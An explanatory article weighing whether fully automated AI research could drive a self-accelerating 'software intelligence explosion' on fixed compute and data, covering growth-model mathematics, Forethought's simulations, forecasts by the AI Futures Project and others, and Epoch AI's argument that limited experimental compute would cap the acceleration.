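# Could AI research automate itself into an intelligence explosion on fixed compute and data?

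## What the question means and how the feedback loop works

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better algorithms alone, while the stock of computer chips and the number of human researchers stay the same. The term comes from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought. For example, an AI company might stop buying chips and collecting data but keep running the chips it has, with AI systems doing the research its scientists used to do. These systems propose changes to how the company trains its models, write the code, run the trials and read the results. Each improvement gives the company AI researchers that are more capable or need less compute to run, and they then work on the next improvement. Progress might keep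 getting faster, or it might slow down as the easy improvements run out.

In practice, AI companies are adding computing power. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to it in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Analysts hold computing power fixed anyway because new chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years, whereas a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to study the software loop separately. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

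### Compute, efficiency and what stays fixed

Compute means computing power, and AI companies divide it among three uses. Training compute is used for the runs that produce models, and experimental compute for trial runs that test ideas. Inference compute is used to run finished models for paying customers or the company's own staff.

Experiments take up a larger share of AI companies' compute than most people expect. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the run that produces a named model as the last step of a long search. Before that run, companies use compute for experiments at various scales, for generating synthetic data and for models they never release. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training or inference. It estimates that Anthropic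 spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference for the products it sold.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that doubles its efficiency can therefore do with its existing chips what would otherwise have taken twice as many.

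The last term is cognitive labour, the thinking work in research, whether people or AI systems do it. An automated researcher is a model running on inference compute, so the company's supply of cognitive labour depends on how many chips it assigns to this work and how much research the models do per chip.

"Fixed" compute means a constant number of chips, but the company can still do two things. The first is to move chips from one use to another. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a model can afterwards run many copies. Forethought estimates that in early 2025 the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, with each copy producing about ten words a second. Companies have begun to shift compute toward running models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference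 had grown 100-fold in six months, which Cunningham and colleagues take as a sign of how much AI now contributes to research. A company can continue this shift only until every spare chip is running AI researchers, and it needs chips for experiments too.

The company can also get more useful work from each chip by repeatedly improving its algorithms, and this drives the feedback loop.

Fixed data means the company gathers no new text, recordings or human demonstrations from outside. It can still filter the data it has, and its models can generate new training data, called synthetic data. Chan and colleagues count better synthetic data as a software advance, so it is part of the feedback loop.

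### Good's argument and the gap in it

The statistician I. J. Good gave the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design machines better than itself. Those machines could do the same in turn, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. (The repetition is only implicit in Good's text, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes.)

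The premises establish that each machine can be better than the last, but not how fast the machines improve. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages a 5% improvement, and the gain keeps halving with each generation. No machine in the line will ever be even 22% better than the first. Or suppose the gain stays at 10% but each generation takes twice as long to design as the one before. Improvement then continues without end, but it slows down. Cunningham and colleagues make the same criticism of Good, arguing that the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if a shortage of some other input holds the loop back.

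The outcome therefore depends on how much each improvement adds to the research workforce compared with how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one automated researcher writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, two researchers take three months to write the six, and four researchers take four and a half months to write the eighteen. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

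Now suppose that the second doubling needs only three papers, and that each later doubling needs 1.5 times as many as the one before. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, so progress speeds up. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last. The workforce then grows as fast as the difficulty, so every doubling takes two months.

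### The growth model

Economists have a standard equation for this contest. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies, and several recent models of AI research build on it:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. R is research input, the amount of research effort at a given moment. The constant δ (delta) sets how productive each unit of that effort is.

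The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress in a month. Economists usually assume a lower value because people working at the same time try some of the same ideas and have to coordinate. At λ = 0.7, for instance, doubling the research input raises the rate of progress by about 62%.

The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a proportional growth rate:

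growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given research input can produce if β = 1, and cuts it by about 29% if β = 0.5. The rate falls because researchers can make each discovery only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

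While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies add staff and equipment. Automation changes this. Ord writes research labour as the product of chips and efficiency, R = C × A, so that when efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. Putting this into the equation and holding C constant leaves

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant and efficiency grows exponentially. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls, and progress continues but slows.

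Researchers usually express the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the "returns to research effort", following earlier work in economics. Progress accelerates when r is above one, holds a steady rate when r equals one and fades when r is below one. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. It crosses one at the same point.)

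For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, R^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of research input equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio r is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, or the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. This lets analysts estimate r from the record of human research, before AI research is automated. Their estimates for different kinds of software range from below one to above one.

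The short formula R = C × A assumes that AI does all of the research. It also treats savings in training compute as savings in the compute needed to run a model. These are different quantities, though Forethought expects them to improve at roughly similar rates. The formula counts only cognitive labour, so it leaves out time spent waiting for experiments. Tadepalli, who works from the same growth law, says his own model leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute. Since A stands for efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of equally able researchers, so Ord suggests that "labour explosion" would be a more precise name than "intelligence explosion". He regards the result as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

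### A worked example

Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after automation takes six months, about the pace Forethought estimated for AI software in early 2025. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r − 1), so each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
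|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.81 | 4.9 months | 0.9 months | 28 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 7.4 months | 39 months | 182 months |

Ten doublings make the algorithms 1,024 times as efficient. That takes a little over two years at r = 1.3, five years at r = 1 and about fifteen years at r = 0.7. The difference is small at first. The company completes its second doubling after about eleven months at r = 1.3 and about thirteen at r = 0.7, a gap that measurement noise could easily hide. By the end of the second year, efficiency has risen more than 64-fold at r = 1.3 and a little over eightfold at r = 0.7.

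Setting β to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but an r of 1.3 then requires λ = 1.3, which is above the limit of 1 that duplicated effort implies. The alternative is to set λ to 1 and let β vary. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so ten doublings take about 32 months at r = 1.3 and about 321 months at r = 0.7. The threshold stays at r = 1, but progress speeds up or slows down at a different rate on either side of it, so r alone does not determine a timetable.

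### Full automation, acceleration and infinite growth

Fully automating research means that AI can do the work. It does not guarantee an explosion, though discussions of the subject often treat it as if it did. Cunningham and colleagues define the threshold as the point at which AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost, and they note that a company could reach it and still employ people.

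Crossing the threshold would probably bring a large jump in the speed of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI researchers cost about as much to run as current systems do, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. But this jump would happen only once, and with r below one, progress would then start to slow from its new, higher speed. The total improvement might still be large. In one Forethought example, r is 0.7 and efficiency doubles in the first month after automation. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but AI software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

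Self-sustaining acceleration is the stronger claim that the growth rate itself keeps rising with no increase in chips, staff or any other outside input. It does not require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate even though AI never takes over every research task, provided that efficiency grows fast enough and the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks fast enough. Acceleration also doesn't have to last. The exponents can change as research proceeds, and r must eventually fall because there is a limit to what a given set of chips can do.

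Chan and colleagues use a looser definition, under which an intelligence explosion compresses years of progress into months or less. One large jump in speed could meet this definition without any further acceleration. A growth rate that rose slowly for decades would meet only the strict definition, because it would not compress progress very much.

The strongest claim is that growth becomes literally infinite, and Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for this case. The growth model does predict it. In the worked example with r = 1.3, efficiency becomes infinite after about 32 months, because the doubling times shrink so fast that an unlimited number of them fit into that period. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Analysts normally assume that the equation stops matching reality before then.

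Ord also shows that the infinity depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in rounds, because someone has to design a change, train or adjust a model and put it to work before the next round can benefit. If no round can take less than a week, for example, only a limited number fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so efficiency stays finite however large the gains become, though its growth can still outpace every exponential curve. Ord considers it plausible that the growth rate would first rise as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth would settle into a very fast but steady exponential, then level off as efficiency approaches its ceiling.

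## The view that automated research would keep speeding itself up

People who expect a software intelligence explosion think research would get much faster as soon as AI could do all of it, because AI companies' existing chips could run far more automated researchers than the companies have employees. They also think r would probably be above one at that point, so research would keep speeding itself up. Eth and Davidson made this case in a March 2025 analysis for Forethought, which later turned it into a simulation. Other forecasters have reached similar conclusions from different evidence.

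### From chips to researchers

Once a company has trained a model that can do all of its research, it can run copies of the model on the chips it used for training. Eth and Davidson expect the number of copies to grow as models get larger. Under a rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a company with 100 times as much training compute should make its model about ten times larger and train it on about ten times as much data. The compute needed to run a model rises roughly in line with its size, so each copy would need about ten times as much, and the company could run about ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expected that within a few years the chips used for a leading training run would be able to run many millions of copies.

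Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce from the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that models produce. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat that average as one researcher's daily output. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of about a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

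The weak point is the 500,000 figure, which measures how much text the models produced in a working day. They may have got less done in that time than a person would. The first AI systems to match experts may also need to think for much longer than the experts do. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which an AI needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so that ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, roughly the number a leading company already employs. They argue that this would not last long, because efficiency was quadrupling every year even with people doing the research.

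### From researchers to speed

Making the workforce a thousand times larger would speed up progress by less than a thousand times. Eth and Davidson roughly estimated that efficiency, which was doubling about every six months, might at first double every month or two. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, works through the calculation. It defines full automation as the point where a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies cognitive labour by 900.

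Progress speeds up by much less than 900 times, partly because research also needs experimental compute, which stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden give cognitive labour and experimental compute equal weight, so making every researcher 30 times faster speeds up progress by the square root of 30, or about 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers helps less, because they duplicate some work. With λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, set at 0.6, the gain is 30^0.3, or about 2.8 times. Together the two changes make software progress about 15 times faster.

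Surveys give figures of a similar size. Five AI researchers who considered the same scenario expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5. Forethought converts this average to a speed-up of about 10 times for software, assuming that software accounts for half of all progress. When the researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. Forethought chose a more cautious median of 8 because weaker AI systems will probably have found many of the easiest improvements before full automation arrives.

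The calculation depends heavily on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, and Forethought sets it at one. At that value, more cognitive labour always speeds up research, however few experiments the company can run. Critics dispute this assumption.

### Whether the speed would keep rising

After the initial jump, the outcome depends on r. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r, after allowing for fixed compute, was between about 0.5 and 2. They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" but that nobody could be confident either way. If one occurred, they thought AI software might soon be doubling every few days or faster.

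Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. They use the average values from the three areas, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume the first doubling takes four and a half months. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

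This timetable is probably too fast for its value of r, because it uses a λ of 1.40, and duplicated effort implies that λ is at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months. However, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any initial jump, which would shorten the time.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

The simulation combines the initial jump with the feedback loop and adds a limit on how efficient software can become. The result depends mostly on the initial speed-up, the starting value of r and the distance to the limit. A fourth quantity, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles.

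| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in orders of magnitude of efficiency | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The program runs many times, each time drawing the four values independently at random. It draws the distance uniformly from between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude. It draws the other three values uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The value of r includes only the contribution of cognitive labour, since compute stays fixed.

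Each run moves forward one doubling at a time. Forethought counts software as doubled when the improvement helps as much as running twice as many copies would, and it assumes that a doubling has recently taken three months. After an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. After every doubling, the program lowers r by a fixed amount, so that r reaches zero at the limit.

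Forethought reports the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate, which includes progress from added compute. Since it attributes half of that progress to software, six years of software progress count as three years of AI progress. For comparison, OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

| Amount of AI progress | Chance of fitting into a year | Chance of fitting into four months |
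|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The 57% figure depends largely on the initial speed-up. Making six years of software progress in one year requires an average speed-up of six, and about 60% of the draws start above that. With every quantity at its median, r falls below one a sixth of the way to the limit, when efficiency has risen by a little under two orders of magnitude. Until then, progress speeds up by at most about a third. Most of the gain in the median case therefore comes from the initial eightfold jump, and r matters mainly because it determines how long the higher speed lasts.

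Fitting ten years of progress into one is harder, because it requires an average speed-up of 20. Forethought finds that software progress can accelerate for long enough if the limit is more than ten orders of magnitude away and r stays high until research gets close to it. It considers that combination plausible but unlikely.

In another version of the simulation, AI's contribution to research builds up over five years before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one is 59%, but the chance of ten years in one rises to 32%. This version starts with less advanced software. Forethought thinks the increase probably comes from the higher values of r and the more distant limit used in this version.

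Forethought describes the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers. The simulation assumes AI progress follows smooth trends, so it leaves out both a radically new approach to AI and the possibility that current methods stop working soon after automation. It also assumes the company never pauses to let people check what its systems are doing.

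### The time it takes to train each new model

A better training method does little to improve automated researchers until the company trains a model with it, and training a leading model can take three months or more. If every generation of models took that long to train, progress could be slow however quickly the researchers found improvements.

Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. In their example, a training run takes two months and researchers then make training 30 times as efficient. The company could finish the next run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. If it could do this with every generation, the runs would take 60 days, then 20, then about 7, and all of them together would take no more than 90 days.

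But the company also wants to use those gains to increase capability, and it can't use the same gain for both. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates how much this slows the acceleration. His rough median estimate is that software must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which uses up one more doubling. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more in the most extreme scenarios, such as when one doubling would otherwise be enough and the company needs two.

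Davidson's count is slightly too low. Researchers have to find the sixth doubling too, and finding it makes later improvements harder without making the AI researchers any more capable. With p at 0.3, adding this to the growth model raises the count to about six and a half doublings. The threshold stays at r = 1, because the company needs shorter runs only if progress is getting faster. At r = 1 the pace is constant, so training can keep taking the same time and every gain can go to capability. In the model, using some of the gains for shorter runs slows the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, using the count of one extra doubling, the probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points.

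The delay is longer if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Davidson modelled a company whose runs still take 100 days when AI takes over its research. He treats the explosion as complete when the equations reach infinity. In one case, the explosion took about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. With 30-day runs at the start, the 16 months fell to 10. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months unless training times fall first or the company finds large improvements that need no retraining.

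Two assumptions behind the reply are uncertain. A run that needs half as much compute finishes in half the time only if the company can spread the work across its chips well enough. If it can't, Davidson says, retraining could cause a much longer delay. The efficiency gains must also hold in smaller runs. Some algorithms help much more in large runs, so a company that shrank its runs might lose part of the benefit. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much training time would slow progress. A company could avoid some of the delay by improving a model it has already trained, for instance with brief extra training or better software tools.

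### Choosing better experiments

In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects improvements in research taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results, and it is especially valuable when compute is fixed. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month and one in 50 leads to an improvement. If an AI chose well enough for one in ten to succeed, the company would find ten improvements a month instead of two, using the same chips.

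Two members of the group, Kokotajlo and Lifland, had already forecast how fast AI might advance with training compute held fixed. Their *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) divided the path to superintelligence into four milestones. They estimated how long people working without AI would need to get from each milestone to the next, and how much AI at each milestone would speed up software progress. Their dates assume that the first milestone arrives in March 2027.

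| Milestone | Speed-up from AI | Time to the next milestone without AI's help | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human coder | 5 times | 4 years | March 2027 |
| AI matches the best human AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| AI is vastly better than any human AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| AI is vastly better than people at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

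In the forecast, the work between the second and third milestones would take humans 19 years without AI, but it takes about four months because AI speeds up research 25-fold at the start of that period and 250-fold by the end. The 80% range for the last date runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

Very large speed-ups are easier to reach if separate gains multiply. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on the same forecast, describes how research could in principle go 2,500 times faster. AI might choose experiments ten times as well and learn five times as much from each, and the rest of the gain would come from savings such as fewer bugs. But better choices can add only so much. In the example of 100 experiments a month, a company whose experiments all succeeded would find 50 times as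 many improvements as before. To go faster than that, it would need larger improvements from each experiment.

In the AI Futures Project's newer model, taste alone can keep progress accelerating, which the group calls a "taste-only singularity". This happens if AI's taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. r measures much the same balance, but for a workforce that grows in numbers instead of skill. In some simulations, AI goes from matching the best researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, progress fades, and the company needs more compute to reach superintelligence.

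Running the model with his own settings, Lifland got a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of coding being fully automated. He raised this to 30% after considering factors outside the model, including AI's effect on chip production. The model lets compute grow, so neither figure is the probability of an intelligence explosion on fixed compute. The group says that only some of the model's settings are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

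### Greenblatt's estimate

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated a roughly 50% chance that a software intelligence explosion is feasible. He calls it a "software-only singularity", which he and Mallen define much as Forethought defines its own term. For the 50% estimate, he also required the acceleration to raise effective compute more than 500-fold above the existing trend, which is about five years of algorithmic progress at the rate he assumed.

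His figures put r close to the threshold of one. He estimated that algorithms were improving by about 3.5 times a year, while companies' hardware grew fourfold and their effective research labour 1.6-fold. He gave compute a weight of 40% in research and labour 60%. His first calculation from these figures contained an error, which he acknowledged. The corrected calculation gives about 1.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of total research input. With compute fixed, only labour grows, so multiplying 1.5 by labour's 60% weight gives an r of 0.9. If algorithms were improving fourfold a year, r would be almost exactly one.

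A company that doubles its training efficiency can use the gain to train a more capable model. Greenblatt then came to think that this probably adds about as much research labour as doubling the number of copies twice, which would raise r to about 1.8. Forethought makes a similar adjustment in its own estimate. The case for acceleration therefore depends partly on how many ordinary researchers a better one can replace, which is hard to measure.

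Greenblatt does not appear to have published an update to his 50% estimate. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he raised his estimate of the chance that AI will be able to do all AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little below 30%. That makes an early test of the feedback loop more likely, but it doesn't change the odds that progress would accelerate once AI had taken over the research.

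### Why Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, would probably have said in early 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months. He thinks automated research will then make so much progress in a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Part of his evidence is that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI.

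Patel was also struck by how quickly AI had improved at mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. By 2025, they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Patel attributes these successes to the systems' great persistence and their ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

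Patel accepts Ord's point that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics, but he thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they often value a solved problem mainly for the theory it produces. AI companies want methods that make training cheaper or models more capable, and they will use a method that works even if nobody can explain why. Working through a long list of plausible ideas would therefore be worth far more to them than to mathematicians.

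AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before it appeared in 2017. Many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, its central mechanism, for handling long sequences of text. If other advances could also be made from known ideas, AI systems that tirelessly combine those ideas could find them sooner than people would.

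Patel's comparison is better evidence for a large initial jump than for lasting acceleration. A backlog of overlooked ideas would speed up research at first, but it would eventually run out, and progress in mathematics is weak evidence of how long that would take. Ideas in AI research also take more compute to check than formal proofs do. A computer can verify a formal proof with little compute, but a company usually has to do trial runs to learn whether a new training method works.

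## The view that fixed compute would stop the acceleration

Researchers at Epoch AI have made the main case against a software intelligence explosion. They argue that a company has to test an idea before it can rely on it, that tests need chips, and that extra thinkers can't make up for missing tests.

The growth model leaves out this problem because it treats thinking as the only input to research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the 2024 paper by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, warns that the model overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter and better software does little to reduce the compute they need. It also notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates. One explanation is that more powerful chips let researchers explore more complex algorithms. In that case, software progress would be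 harder without new chips.

Erdil and Matthew Barnett extended the argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Of the software fields they compared, AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, both about three- to fourfold a year. They think this suggests that experiments matter, but accept that it can't show whether more thinking could replace experiments.

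Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month. A million automated researchers could propose thousands of ideas for every one the company can test. They would help at first by picking the most promising ideas, fixing bugs before a run starts and stopping hopeless runs early. Once they had made all these savings, the number of experiments the chips could run would limit progress. Ideas would also keep getting harder to find, so each improvement would take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

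Epoch AI adds that scientists have long been automating parts of their work, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools, without dramatically speeding up science. Erdil and Barnett accept that this is weak evidence about experiments. It shows that research tasks depend on one another, but not how far thinking can replace chips. Erdil and Barnett were also writing before AI systems produced most of the code at leading AI companies.

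### Where the ceiling comes from

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution is constant. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson applies it to AI research in order to examine Epoch AI's argument:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experimental compute, L is cognitive labour and Y is the pace of software progress, each measured as a multiple of its value today. The weight α (alpha) determines how much K and L each matter at the start. Davidson sets it at a half, so a 1% increase in either K or L initially raises Y by about 0.5%.

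The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. It is another way of expressing the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), because σ = 1/(1 − ρ). There are three cases:

- If ρ is zero, σ is one, and with equal weights the pace is the square root of K × L. Unlimited labour would then make progress unlimitedly fast. Davidson and Houlden assumed this case in their simulation.
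- If ρ is negative, σ is below one. Economists call such inputs complements, because a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.
- If ρ is positive, σ is above one and the inputs are substitutes. With enough thinkers, research could continue with no experiments at all.

If K stays at 1, progress has a maximum pace, however many researchers there are and however fast they think. As L grows without limit, L raised to a negative power approaches zero, so the labour term disappears and the pace approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). If ρ is −0.2, this ceiling is 2^5, or 32 times today's pace. If ρ is −0.4, it is 2^2.5, or a little under 6 times.

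| Cognitive labour relative to today | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

With ρ at −0.4, the eightfold initial speed-up that Forethought used as its median would be impossible.

The feedback loop weakens well before the pace reaches the ceiling. As labour becomes plentiful, each extra 1% of it adds less to the pace, and r falls in proportion. Suppose that r, counting only the contribution of labour, is 1.2 at today's balance of labour and compute, which was the median in Forethought's simulation. If labour then grew gradually, r would drop below one after 5.4-fold growth with ρ at −0.2, or 2.3-fold growth with ρ at −0.4. Erdil and Barnett say an explosion would fizzle out after less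 than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency. Davidson wasn't sure how they got this figure, but the calculation above gives a result of that size.

Automation might also increase cognitive labour suddenly, by 900-fold in Forethought's definition of full automation. With ρ at −0.2, research would then go about ten times faster, ignoring duplicated effort, but r would fall from 1.2 to about 0.5. With ρ at −0.4, research would go about five times faster and r would fall to about 0.15. In both cases, progress would jump and then start to slow.

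### A number borrowed from factories

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they cited one for US manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital there was 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Erdil and Barnett argue that complementary inputs are common in other industries and should therefore be expected in AI research too. They call their evidence low-quality and can't rule out a σ of one or more, but they still think an explosion should be considered unlikely by default.

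Davidson gives several reasons to doubt the comparison. Such estimates often come from data where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, but an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. A washing-machine factory also has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, and it can gain much less than an AI company can by improving every part of its process.

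Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms need time to find production methods that suit a new balance of inputs. A firm that suddenly had many more workers would be limited by a shortage of machines at first, but would later find ways to use the extra workers. Davidson thinks automated researchers could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That assumes AI research can be done with far fewer trial runs per idea, and the researchers might need many trial runs to find out how.

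The manufacturing estimate is therefore some reason to expect σ to be below one in AI research, but very little reason to expect a ceiling of six. Davidson has heard of economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, mainly because a ceiling below 10 seems implausible to him, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, given what AI researchers have told him they could do with abundant labour. But the height of the ceiling is what is in dispute, so his range for ρ rests on his judgement of that question, not on measurement. He also concludes that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages, because he finds that the choice of ρ within his range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Yet with only 1,000 times as much labour, progress at ρ = −0.2 is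 already a third as fast as at zero, and r is about 40% as high.

Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without new hardware. He says his view may not differ much from Epoch AI's.

### Running the formula backwards

The formula treats compute and labour in the same way, so it can be tested on the past, when compute was scarce. With ρ at −0.4, a company with today's compute and unlimited labour could go at most six times faster than today, and so could a company with today's staff and unlimited compute. By the formula, a company with today's staff but only a millionth of today's compute would go at about six millionths of today's pace, and doubling its staff would raise that pace by less than 1%.

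AI companies were in roughly this position a decade ago. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, or about a millionfold every nine or ten years. Yet algorithms were improving quickly even then, and companies were hiring people to improve them.

Easier ideas can explain part of the gap. Each year, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for the main stage of training to about a third of what it was the year before, so algorithms were roughly 20,000 times less efficient nine years ago. If β is 1, the same amount of research would have produced a growth rate about 20,000 times as high then as now. This raises the predicted growth rate to about a tenth of today's, which is much less absurd. But easier ideas don't explain why companies paid for more researchers if their work would have added almost nothing.

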